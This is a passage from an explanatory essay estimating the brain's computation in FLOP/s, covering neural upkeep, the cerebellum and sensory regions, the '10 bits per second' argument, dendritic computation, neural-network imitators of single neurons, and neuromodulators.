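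Drift may be a side effect of storing memories in tissue that keeps replacing its parts. It may also reflect new learning, or gradual changes in movement and attention. Neurons that receive the changing signals have to adjust to keep decoding them correctly. In 2022 Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary showed in simulations that neurons could do this by combining homeostatic plasticity with ordinary learning rules, as long as the code was redundant and changed slowly. Some of the brain's redundancy and some of its synaptic changes might therefore exist only to cope with drift. An artificial network with fixed weights has no such drift, so it doesn't need redundancy or weight changes to compensate.

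### What upkeep changes in the estimate

FLOP estimates based on spikes and synapses never included repairing proteins, maintaining resting potentials or refilling idle vesicles, so leaving these processes out doesn't lower the estimates. Computers have similar upkeep. The main memory of most computers leaks charge, so the hardware has to rewrite it many times a second, which uses energy but adds nothing to a FLOP count.

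Excluding housekeeping does change energy comparisons. If housekeeping takes 11 to 45% of the brain's 20 watts, 11 to 18 watts remain for everything else. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain's apparent efficiency then rises from 5 × 10¹³ FLOPs per joule to as much as 9 × 10¹³. A fair comparison would also exclude the energy a computer uses for cooling and refreshing its memory.

Upkeep can affect the FLOP estimate indirectly if the firing rate is calculated from energy use. Lennie assumed that the sodium and potassium pumps use half of the neocortex's energy, and calculated a rate of 0.16 Hz. If housekeeping took only 11% and the pumps used all the rest, his calculation would give about 0.7 Hz, and so about four times as many FLOPs. Estimates that use recorded firing rates avoid this problem.

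Energy use can also change when spike counts do not. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022), mice on restricted food used 29% less energy on excitatory currents in the visual cortex than control mice, but their neurons fired at the same rate. An estimate based on spikes would therefore give the same energy use for both groups. The food-restricted mice also represented what they saw less precisely.

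The FLOP estimate counts only the upkeep that uses spikes, and sleep is the clearest example. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and their neurons keep firing during that time. If all of that activity were dispensable, the 10²⁴ FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assign to 30 years of human learning would fall to about 7 × 10²³, a small change for an estimate that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

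Even this saving may not be available, because some artificial learners use replay too. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, published in 2015, stored its recent experiences and trained on each one about eight times on average. Replay let it learn more from each experience and kept it from depending too heavily on the latest ones. A machine that learns from a fixed set of examples can mix old and new ones from the start, so it needs a separate replay phase less than one that learns continuously.

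Artificial networks that learn continuously may also need a form of homeostatic plasticity. In a 2024 paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on a long series of image recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th because the networks gradually lost their ability to learn. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented this. Like synaptic scaling, the resets need far less computation than the learning they protect.

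## How much of the brain is needed for thinking rather than for sensing and moving?

Besides maintaining itself, a brain interprets signals from the senses and controls a body. A machine that only reads, reasons and writes has no limbs to coordinate, so it might not need much of this activity. How much it could omit depends on how much of the brain is used for sensing and movement, and on whether the same tissue also helps with thinking.

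### The cerebellum by several measures

About 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and balance. Most of these are tiny granule cells. The cerebral cortex has 16.3 billion neurons, and the rest of the brain has 0.7 billion (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*).

A granule cell receives only four or five inputs, compared with thousands for a typical cortical neuron. Granule cells signal mainly to Purkinje cells. A human has roughly 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, each with up to about 200,000 inputs, which makes 3 to 6 × 10¹² synapses.

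| Measure | Cerebellum | Rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 20% |
| Mass | about 10% | about 90% |
| Energy | under 10% | over 90% |
| Synapses, if the brain has 10¹⁴ | 3 to 6% | 94 to 97% |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 9 to 17% | 83 to 91% |

The last row uses the 3 Hz that Howarth and colleagues estimate for granule cells, and 1 Hz elsewhere. If the rest of the brain averages only 0.16 Hz, which is Lennie's figure for the cortex, the cerebellum's share rises to about half.

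Leaving out the cerebellum would cut the brain's neuron count to a fifth but reduce its synapse count by only a few per cent. Most of the usual FLOP estimate depends on spikes through synapses, so the neuron count is a poor guide to how much computation this would save. Carlsmith's allowance for firing decisions does depend on the number of neurons, but a cell with five inputs presumably needs less computation than one with thousands.

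The higher estimate of the brain's synapses, 10¹⁵, is also doubtful because it is calculated as if granule cells had as many synapses as cortical neurons. Without the granule cells, the other 17 billion neurons would need nearly 60,000 synapses each to reach 10¹⁵, more than three times the number Lennie used for the human cortex. A total closer to 10¹⁴ is more plausible.

Elephants are another reason not to rely on neuron counts. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The researchers suggest that this concentration is related to specialised sensing and movement.

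### The share of the cortex that senses and moves

In 1997 David Van Essen and Heather Drury estimated that visual areas cover about 27% of the human neocortex. In macaques the share is about half. Commonly quoted figures for touch and movement are 7 or 8% each, which brings the human total to a little over 40%. Hearing and the other senses raise it to roughly half.

The boundary between sensing and thinking is partly a matter of definition. Some areas classed as visual recognise faces, tools or written words, which many people would call thinking. The number of neurons in the cortex also varies. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, three studies found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by a factor of about two.

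### People with missing brain tissue

A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China whose doctors discovered this when she went to hospital with dizziness. She did not speak intelligibly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven. As an adult she was unsteady and slurred her speech slightly, but she understood language, had married and had a daughter.

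Some people born without a cerebellum can think and talk, even though they lack 80% of the usual number of neurons. The cerebellum may still contribute to thinking in other people, because other regions may take over its work when a brain develops without one. Damage later in life can do more harm. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with cerebellar disease who had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning, spatial tasks and language. Published cases of people born without a cerebellum are also a biased sample, because doctors may never scan those with mild symptoms and some of those with severe symptoms die young.

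Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. In 2004 Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 children who had this operation, called a hemispherectomy, at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Of the 53 children with IQ scores from before and after surgery, 34 (64%) had a change of less than 15 points, or one standard deviation. A 2024 study of 44 patients, described in *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis*, also found stable cognition in 64%.

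Many of these children scored far below average before surgery, because of their epilepsy and the condition that caused it, so a stable score could still be a low one. The hemisphere they lost was also diseased. It may have contributed little, or its seizures may have disrupted the healthy hemisphere, which in some children had probably already taken over some of its functions. The results therefore show that a child can lose a damaged hemisphere without becoming much less able, but they don't show that half of a healthy brain is unnecessary.

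Individual outcomes are better evidence of what one hemisphere can do. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports on a series of patients who had one hemisphere surgically disconnected. Two later completed university, and six (26%) had significant cognitive impairment. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who, at ages four to eight, lost the use of the hemisphere that normally handles language. Their verbal comprehension returned to the normal range over three to eight years, but grammar, word repetition and verbal fluency remained weak.

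Studies of survivors can make outcomes look better than they are. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* (2025) enrolled 34 people who had had such operations but analysed only 22, mainly because nine could not complete the brain scans. Even patients who think and speak well usually have lasting weakness in the arm and leg on one side and lasting loss of half their field of view.

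The best outcomes suggest that half the usual cortex can be enough for university-level thinking. That half includes sensory and motor areas, so the part left for everything else may be only about a quarter of a normal cortex.

### Ten bits per second

A different argument starts from how little people do with all this tissue. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. The calculation counts how many different actions a person could have taken, and ignores variations that don't matter to the task. An expert typist produces two words per second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so

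2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow movement doesn't seem to explain the limit on how fast people process information. In one contest, a player looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. He therefore took in 11.8 bits per second while hardly moving.

| Activity | Bits per second |
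|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The figure of 10 is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister consider the speech figure too high, because it does not fully allow for redundancy in language.

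The senses take in far more information than the roughly 10 bits per second at which people think and act. Each cone, the type of light-sensitive cell that detects colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister divide about a billion by 10 to get a ratio of 10⁸, which they call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. The eye does part of this reduction, since the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second. The rest of the brain must therefore reduce the rate by a factor of about 10⁷.

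Zheng and Meister find it easy to see why the "outer brain", which handles the senses and muscles, needs so many neurons, but they are puzzled that the "inner brain", which works with the few bits that matter for a decision, has so many too. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons, as many as the primary visual cortex. Yet a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings from simple decision experiments, and a fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000.

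If circuits that small could do the inner brain's work, a machine might need only a tiny fraction of the inner brain's neurons. But the 2,000-neuron model makes only one kind of simple choice, and flies can't learn subjects like chemistry, as people can. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggests that the extra neurons may let people switch rapidly between tasks that each require a different 10 bits, as a driver does when glancing from the mirror to the speedometer. Nobody has worked out how large a circuit this switching would require.

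Critics object that the calculation leaves out most of what the nervous system controls. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a vastly higher rate, although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025 titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Angle roughly estimates 465 bits per second for basic posture alone in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He runs a company that makes high-bandwidth brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

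*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) accepts the low rate but argues that it covers only high-level choices. Deciding to turn one face of a Rubik's cube takes a few bits, while making the turn requires grip, joint movements and constant correction by touch. The rate may also vary. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people following a moving target used more information to correct errors as the task became harder.

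People may also learn from sights and sounds they never consciously notice. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to a 40° range of angles instead of 180°. Learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example shows that a large change in wiring can reflect little information, but it covers only one simple fact about the kittens' surroundings.

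### Short answers can take a lot of work

Even if the figure of 10 bits per second is right, it doesn't limit how much computation the brain does to produce those bits. In 2020 a team of computer scientists factored a 250-digit number, which took about 2,700 years of processor time, or nearly 2 × 10²⁰ clock cycles. The answer was a prime number that fits into 415 bits. A chess player may likewise think for ten minutes about which of 32 legal moves to make. The choice carries at most five bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second, however many positions the player considered.

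Paul Christiano uses a similar example, the satisfiability problem, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. The problem is to determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The answer is one bit, but a formula with 50 variables has about 10¹⁵ combinations. Shortcuts work for many formulas, but most computer scientists think that for the hardest ones, no method is much faster than trying every combination.

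These examples show that we can't tell from the output rate of human thought whether it takes a lot of computation, though they don't show that it does. The 10-bit figure alone is therefore no reason to lower a FLOP estimate.

### Can a machine leave out the sensory and motor regions?

People born blind or deaf can reason as well as anyone else, which suggests that thinking does not require any particular sense. But the brain regions that usually serve a missing sense may still contribute to thinking. In 2004, Amir Amedi and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age. The blind participants made more mistakes when thinking of verbs to go with nouns, so their visual cortex seems to have taken on some language processing. Zheng and Meister note that parts of the cerebellum are dedicated to cognition and connect to the prefrontal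 cortex instead of the motor cortex.

Sighted people also use vision to think, for example when they picture how a machine fits together. Many jobs that people call mental involve reading graphs, inspecting samples or handling equipment. A machine that replaced a laboratory scientist would need some form of vision and movement, even if it could manage without balance or digestion.

Christiano makes a more general argument against large subtractions. He thinks that some tasks use most of the brain, and that the brain does them within a factor of 10 to 100 as efficiently as the best possible method. He points out that computers in the 1960s already ran some nearly optimal algorithms, such as those for sorting. A brain that can do an enormous variety of tasks should be close to optimal on a few of them too.

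The argument is plausible for a machine that has to match people at everything, but it is less useful for estimating what thinking alone requires. The tasks that use most of the brain may be ones like tennis, which combine vision, movement and quick decisions. The brain is clearly far from efficient at some mental tasks, such as multiplying long numbers, which a cheap calculator does faster than any person. Christiano's factor of 10 to 100 also leaves considerable room for savings even on the brain's best task.

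### How large a reduction the evidence allows

If a machine could leave out the whole cerebellum and every sensory and motor area of the cortex, about half of the brain's spikes through synapses would remain, so Carlsmith's central estimate would fall from 10¹⁵ to about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The reduction could reach a factor of three or four if cortical neurons fire as rarely as Lennie calculated, because the cerebellum would then account for a larger share of the total.

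The best hemispherectomy outcomes might justify dividing the estimate by two again. But this reduction has nothing to do with sensing or moving, and it may overlap with the reduction from removing duplicated information, so the estimate should not count both in full.

The same subtraction leaves about a tenth of the brain's neurons. Reducing the computation estimate tenfold would be reasonable only if most of the computation went into deciding when neurons fire and a granule cell needed as much as a cortical neuron. Even a twofold reduction is probably too much for a machine that also has to see and handle objects.

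## Does each neuron compute like a small network?

Leaving out duplicate neurons or sensory regions would lower the estimate of the brain's computation, because a machine would have fewer spikes to process. Including dendrites could raise it again by increasing the computation that each spike represents. The usual estimate ignores a neuron's branching shape and treats it as a point neuron, which adds up its inputs in one place. But in the upper layers of the human cortex, a pyramidal cell's dendrites have an average combined length of 11.6 millimetres, about twice as much as in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*.

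If each dendritic branch processes its own inputs and passes on only the result, a neuron works more like a small network than a single unit. Some calculations suggest that this increases the computation per neuron by only about a tenth. Another implies a total for the brain two million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires.

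### How dendrites combine inputs

Inputs to a dendrite can interact even if the branch is just a passive cable. An excitatory synapse opens channels that pull the local voltage towards a fixed level, about 70 millivolts above rest, and the pull weakens as the voltage approaches it. If one synapse has a fifth of the branch's resting conductance, it raises the voltage by 70 × 0.2/1.2, or 11.7 millivolts. Two such synapses side by side raise it by 70 × 0.4/1.4, or 20 millivolts, instead of the 23.3 that adding their separate effects would give. On separate branches, their effects would add up almost fully at the cell body. The order of inputs also matters, because signals from the tip of a branch take longer to reach the cell body. Inputs that start at the tip and move inwards arrive together and have a larger combined effect than the same inputs in the opposite order.

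Dendrites also contain channels that open when the voltage rises. Strong input to one branch can therefore trigger a dendritic spike, a local pulse that may or may not make the whole neuron fire. Sodium channels produce dendritic spikes that last a few milliseconds. Calcium channels can produce much longer ones that spread through most of the cell.

NMDA receptors make the effect of one synapse depend on its neighbours. They respond to glutamate, but at a neuron's resting voltage magnesium ions block most of their channels. The block weakens as the voltage rises. In a standard formula that Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens published in 1990, the unblocked share at a typical magnesium concentration is

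B(V) = 1/(1 + 0.28 × e^(−0.062V))

where V is the voltage in millivolts. The share is 4% at −70, close to the resting voltage, 23% at −40 and 51% at −20. A single input therefore has little effect through these receptors. Several inputs to the same branch raise the voltage, which unblocks more channels, which raises the voltage further. This can produce an NMDA spike that lasts for tens of milliseconds or more.

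Human dendrites may also be able to compute exclusive or (XOR), which means responding to input A alone or input B alone but not to both together. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, and found dendritic spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) explains that moderate input opens the channels responsible, while excessive input inactivates them. A and B together could then be too strong to produce the response that either produces alone. A point neuron with one threshold cannot compute XOR, because if A and B each exceed the threshold alone, their sum exceeds it too.

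Even with these mechanisms, a neuron could still compute fairly simply. Active channels might only compensate for the weakening of distant inputs, so that the cell adds its inputs much as a point neuron does. Or they might apply one nonlinear operation to the cell's total input, or a separate one in each branch. *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making* points out that the answer may depend on the patterns of input that neurons receive during behaviour, which tissue slices do not reproduce.

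### What dendrites do in living animals

Dendritic spikes occur in intact brains. In 2013 Spencer Smith and colleagues recorded from single dendrites in mice and found that visual stimuli triggered spikes, and that these spikes strengthened the neurons' output, as The Scientist reported. A review, *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?*, describes NMDA spikes that helped neurons in the visual cortex of both awake and lightly anaesthetised mice respond to edges at particular angles.

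Jason Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that, in rats, dendrites spiked five times as often as the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons during deep sleep, and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the brain's energy use. Carlsmith reasons that if so, the spikes must be important for something, because energy is scarce. However, methods at the time mostly recorded one part of a neuron at a time, so the researchers could not tell how often a dendritic spike affected its own cell's output.

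Newer recordings from several parts of the same neuron show much less independent activity. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) used a fluorescent voltage indicator to observe the cell body and several dendrites at once in the upper layers of the mouse cortex. The voltages of dendrites more than 300 micrometres apart had a correlation of 0.73 in anaesthetised mice and 0.50 in awake mice. Measurement noise would have limited the correlation between even identical voltages to about 0.94 and 0.85, respectively.

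Brief events confined to one dendritic branch occurred 3.25 times per minute in awake mice, and none triggered a spike at the cell body. Wong-Campos and colleagues conclude that these dendrites act largely as a single electrical unit.

This is hard to reconcile with Moore's tenfold ratio, though the conditions differed. The mice were resting, whereas the rats were exploring, and the imaging covered only the dendrites that upper-layer cells extend towards the brain's surface. The lower correlation in awake mice also allows for some local processing.

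Other evidence is closer to the 2026 result. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, note that earlier studies of several cortical areas generally found little local dendritic activity in awake animals. They imaged calcium in CA3, part of the hippocampus, while mice navigated a virtual corridor. Dendritic activity usually coincided with activity in the cell body, but the match was weaker farther from the cell body. Some fast calcium spikes seemed to start in the dendrites, and the cell body was often more active for a while afterwards.

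*Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of independence in the same cell type, using fast voltage imaging while mice searched for water in virtual environments. According to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, dendrites generally matched the cell body in familiar surroundings. When the water moved, distant dendrites were slower to change and kept traces of the old location. In an entirely new environment, they changed before the cell body did.

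In *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026), the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau says that CA3 neurons are so densely interconnected that some of the dendrites' apparent independence could come from the surrounding network. The differences between dendrites and cell body also appeared as the animals learned. If dendrites store recent experience, a machine may need more computation or memory for learning without needing more for each spike.

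### A network that imitates one neuron

The highest estimate of a neuron's complexity comes from computer simulations. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how large an artificial network had to be to imitate a single cell. They used a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron deep in the cortex. The model included the cell's dendrites, ion channels and synapses. They gave it random patterns of incoming spikes and recorded the resulting voltage and spikes at the cell body every millisecond.

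The imitator was a temporal convolutional network, which uses learned filters to detect patterns in the last few dozen milliseconds of input. At every millisecond, the first layer applies its filters to the incoming spikes, and each later layer applies its filters to the previous layer's output.

The researchers added layers until the network matched the model cell with 99% accuracy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). This took five to eight layers, usually with about 1,000 units in total. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

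The accuracy measure for spikes is the AUC, the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond when the cell fired than in a random one when it did not. A 2020 version of the study reported an AUC of 0.9911, and the network explained 94.6% of the variance in voltage. Spikes are rare, so an AUC this high still allows many errors. If a cell fires once per second, the network will, on average, rate about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds higher than the one with the spike. If most of those are right next to the spike, the network has only got the timing slightly wrong.

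When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer between its input and output (128 units in the 2020 version) could imitate it. The full model cell therefore needed a deep network mainly because of NMDA receptors acting across its dendrites, not because of its many other biological details.

Human neurons seem harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a comparison in which networks of the same size predicted spikes less accurately for a model human neuron than for a rat one, regardless of how many layers they had. The review attributes this to the human neuron's larger and more complex dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

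*The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), a university press release about this work, presents it as a possible explanation for human cognitive abilities. But the method ranks cells by how hard they are to imitate and does not measure how many operations they need. Larger neurons also tend to have more synapses, which the usual formula already counts.

### Two million times the usual estimate

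Carlsmith calculated how much computation the imitating network would take if a machine used one for every neuron in the brain. He used the 2020 version, which had seven layers, each with 128 channels (sets of filter outputs), and filters that covered 35 milliseconds:

1. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds for each of 128 channels. That is 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond.
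2. The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million steps.
3. The total is about 9 million steps per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds to 10⁷. That makes 10¹⁰ per second.
4. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so one cell takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
5. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

This calculation treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, although most are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. Counting just the 16 billion neurons of the cortex lowers the total to about 3 × 10²⁰. Skipping silent inputs would remove nearly all the work in the first layer, but the other six layers would still take 3.4 million steps per millisecond.

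The brain cannot do all this arithmetic the way a conventional computer would. Its power supply allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, or three to four for each of the 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A conventional computer erases at least eight bits to add two eight-bit numbers, and about 128 to multiply two four-bit numbers. A neuron must therefore get its result through physical processes that this network reproduces very inefficiently, or through operations that erase far fewer bits.

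### Smaller imitators

The size of a network that successfully imitates a neuron is only an upper bound on the computation needed, because a better-designed network might be smaller. Michael London told Quanta Magazine that the team had tried many designs and mostly failed. He also warned that needing 1,000 artificial units does not make a neuron 1,000 times as complex as one unit. The team published its data so that others could look for smaller networks.

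Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a much smaller one. The convolutional network has no memory, so it has to re-examine the recent past at every millisecond. Their model, the ELM neuron, carries a summary of the past forward. Its most compact version, the Branch-ELM, works as follows at each time step:

1. Each synapse keeps a fading trace of its recent spikes.
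2. The model adds up the traces of neighbouring synapses, with learned weights, to get one number per branch.
3. A small network with one hidden layer combines the branch totals with the current values of about 20 memory units, and works out how to change those values.
4. Each memory unit gradually fades at its own learned rate.
5. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the probability of a spike.

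All the models in the table passed the accuracy threshold of 0.991 that Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed. The FLOP/s figures are calculated by assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond. The LSTM is an older general-purpose network with built-in memory.

| Imitator | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
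| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,100 | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The estimate fell by a factor of about 1,000 although the target cell stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the original figure mostly reflected the choice of network. Another Branch-ELM with 45 branches passed the threshold with only 5,329 parameters. Even so, the estimate in the last row is 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range, or about three times if only cortical neurons need such a model.

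The ELM results also support the view that dendrites do more computation than a point neuron model captures. Accuracy fell significantly when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, and good predictions required 10 to 20 memory units, far more than typical simple neuron models have. Within each branch, however, simply adding the inputs was enough. This simplification depended on knowing which synapses were neighbours, and the model did worse when they were grouped incorrectly. The researchers also caution that the model size needed depends on how close a fit is required.

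Less demanding standards have allowed simpler models. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues described a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network,

output = g(Σⱼ aⱼ × s(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ))

where the inner sum adds the inputs xᵢ to branch j, weighted by synaptic strength wᵢ. The function s is the branch's nonlinear response, aⱼ is the branch's influence on the cell body, and g converts the total into a firing rate. This model explained 94% of the variance in the responses of a detailed simulated cell, compared with 82% for a model with one layer. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a simulated upper-layer cell with over 90% accuracy by adding its inputs together and applying a single nonlinear function to the total. They used input patterns similar to those in living animals.

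These percentages are not directly comparable with an AUC of 0.991, which measures how well a model predicts the exact millisecond of each spike. A machine probably doesn't need such precise timing. London concluded from his 2010 study of rats that the cortex carries information mainly in firing rates. If so, the two-layer models may be closer than the deep networks to what the rest of the brain uses.

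The neuron model that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated may also leave out things that real dendrites do. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the study compared one model with another.

### Can the cell do what its imitator can?

A deep network that can predict a neuron can usually learn many other tasks, but this doesn't mean the neuron can do them. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do everything that a supercomputer predicting it can do.

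In the 2020 version of their paper, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed the direct test of teaching a real layer 5 cell to recognise handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

A June 2026 preprint, *What can a neuron compute*, tried something similar in simulation. Its method, TwinProp, uses a deep network that imitates a model rat neuron to calculate how changing each synapse would affect the cell's output. An optimiser then adjusts each synapse's strength and position on the dendrites. After training, the model neuron classified images and sounds more accurately than simple point neurons did. It also solved 10-bit parity, the problem of determining whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the answer, so no single weighted sum with a threshold can solve it. Performance fell markedly when the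 researchers removed the NMDA mechanisms or the branching structure.

This result is better evidence of what a neuron can do than the size of the network needed to imitate it, but a real neuron would also have to find suitable synapses without a deep network to guide it. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, derived a rule for adjusting synaptic strengths and showed in theory that neurons could use it to learn nonlinear computations in their dendrites. Nobody has trained a cell in a living animal to solve 10-bit parity. Although a point neuron cannot solve this task, it is easy for a computer, which can do it with nine XOR operations.

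### What a branching tree allows

Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Carlsmith's project, suggested a way to put an upper limit on the computation in dendrites without knowing exactly what they do. Many models of dendrites divide the cell into subunits, each of which adds some of the inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Because dendrites branch like a tree, each input goes to only one subunit at first, and the results merge on the way to the cell body. This means there can't be more subunits than inputs.

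Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one FLOP and a nonlinear function takes 10. A point neuron needs 1,000 + 10, or 1,010 FLOPs, to process one spike from every input. With ten subunits of 100 inputs each, the calculation is

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The last two terms are for adding the ten results and applying the final function at the cell body. The increase is only 11%, or 11 FLOPs per subunit. If every subunit instead received all 1,000 inputs, as units often do in artificial networks, the total would be 10,120 FLOPs. The tree structure keeps the total low because each input is added only once.

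The argument is weaker if a model has to update the subunits at every time step. Neurons fire rarely. At 1 Hz, 1,000 inputs together deliver an average of one spike per millisecond. A model that performs synaptic operations only when spikes arrive therefore averages one addition per millisecond, while each subunit still takes 11 FLOPs per time step.

| Subunits per neuron | FLOPs for one spike from every input | FLOPs per millisecond at 1 Hz | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
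|---|---|---|---|
| None (point neuron) | 1,010 | 11 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 | 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 | 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 | 10¹⁸ |

Going from no subunits to 1,000 raises the required compute about 12-fold in the second column and 1,000-fold in the third. The upper end of Carlsmith's allowance for firing decisions, a million FLOP/s per neuron, is enough for roughly 100 subunits.

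A program could avoid some of this computation by updating only the subunits that have recently received a spike. If a spike's effect lasts 50 milliseconds, about 39 of 100 subunits would be active at any moment, or about 49 of 1,000. The total for 10¹¹ neurons would then be around 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in both cases. The saving would be smaller if signals from the rest of the cell kept changing the state of quiet branches.

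The estimate therefore depends largely on how many subunits a neuron needs. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus recalled estimates by Bartlett Mel that about five would suffice, and several other experts told Carlsmith that a small number would probably be enough. Five subunits updated every millisecond would bring the total to about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The recordings by Wong-Campos and colleagues, in which the dendrites acted largely as one unit, also suggest a low number, at least for upper-layer cells in resting mice.

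Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, was sceptical that the low compute requirements of small multilayer models settle the question. He doubts that even the detailed simulations neuroscientists generally use capture everything a neuron does, so a simpler model that matches one of them could leave out the same things. He also noted that many nonlinear effects in dendrites are stronger when inputs arrive close together in time and place. A study that delivers inputs at random could miss much of this and so underestimate how many subunits a neuron needs.

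## What do neuromodulators add, and what would it cost to match them?

Neuromodulators can make a neuron respond more or less readily to the same input, strengthen or weaken its synapses, and affect whether it learns from what has just happened. The usual estimate of the brain's computation includes no separate allowance for them. They clearly affect thought and behaviour, but they would raise the estimate only if a machine needed many operations to reproduce their effects.

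### How neuromodulators act

At an ordinary synapse, transmitter crosses a gap of tens of nanometres and acts on one cell within about a millisecond. Most neuromodulators instead spread through the fluid between cells. Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024), in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, describe how this works for dopamine:

1. Neurons in the midbrain send highly branched axons to the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a deep region involved in choosing actions. They usually fire at 0.2 to 10 Hz, with occasional faster bursts.
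2. A spike can make swellings along the axon release vesicles, each containing thousands of dopamine molecules or more.
3. The dopamine spreads out. Its concentration falls about a hundred-million-fold, to the nanomolar range, within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres. The axons then take much of it back up.
4. Dopamine that reaches a receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the receiving cell. This is slower than opening an ion channel directly, and the effect typically begins after tens of milliseconds.

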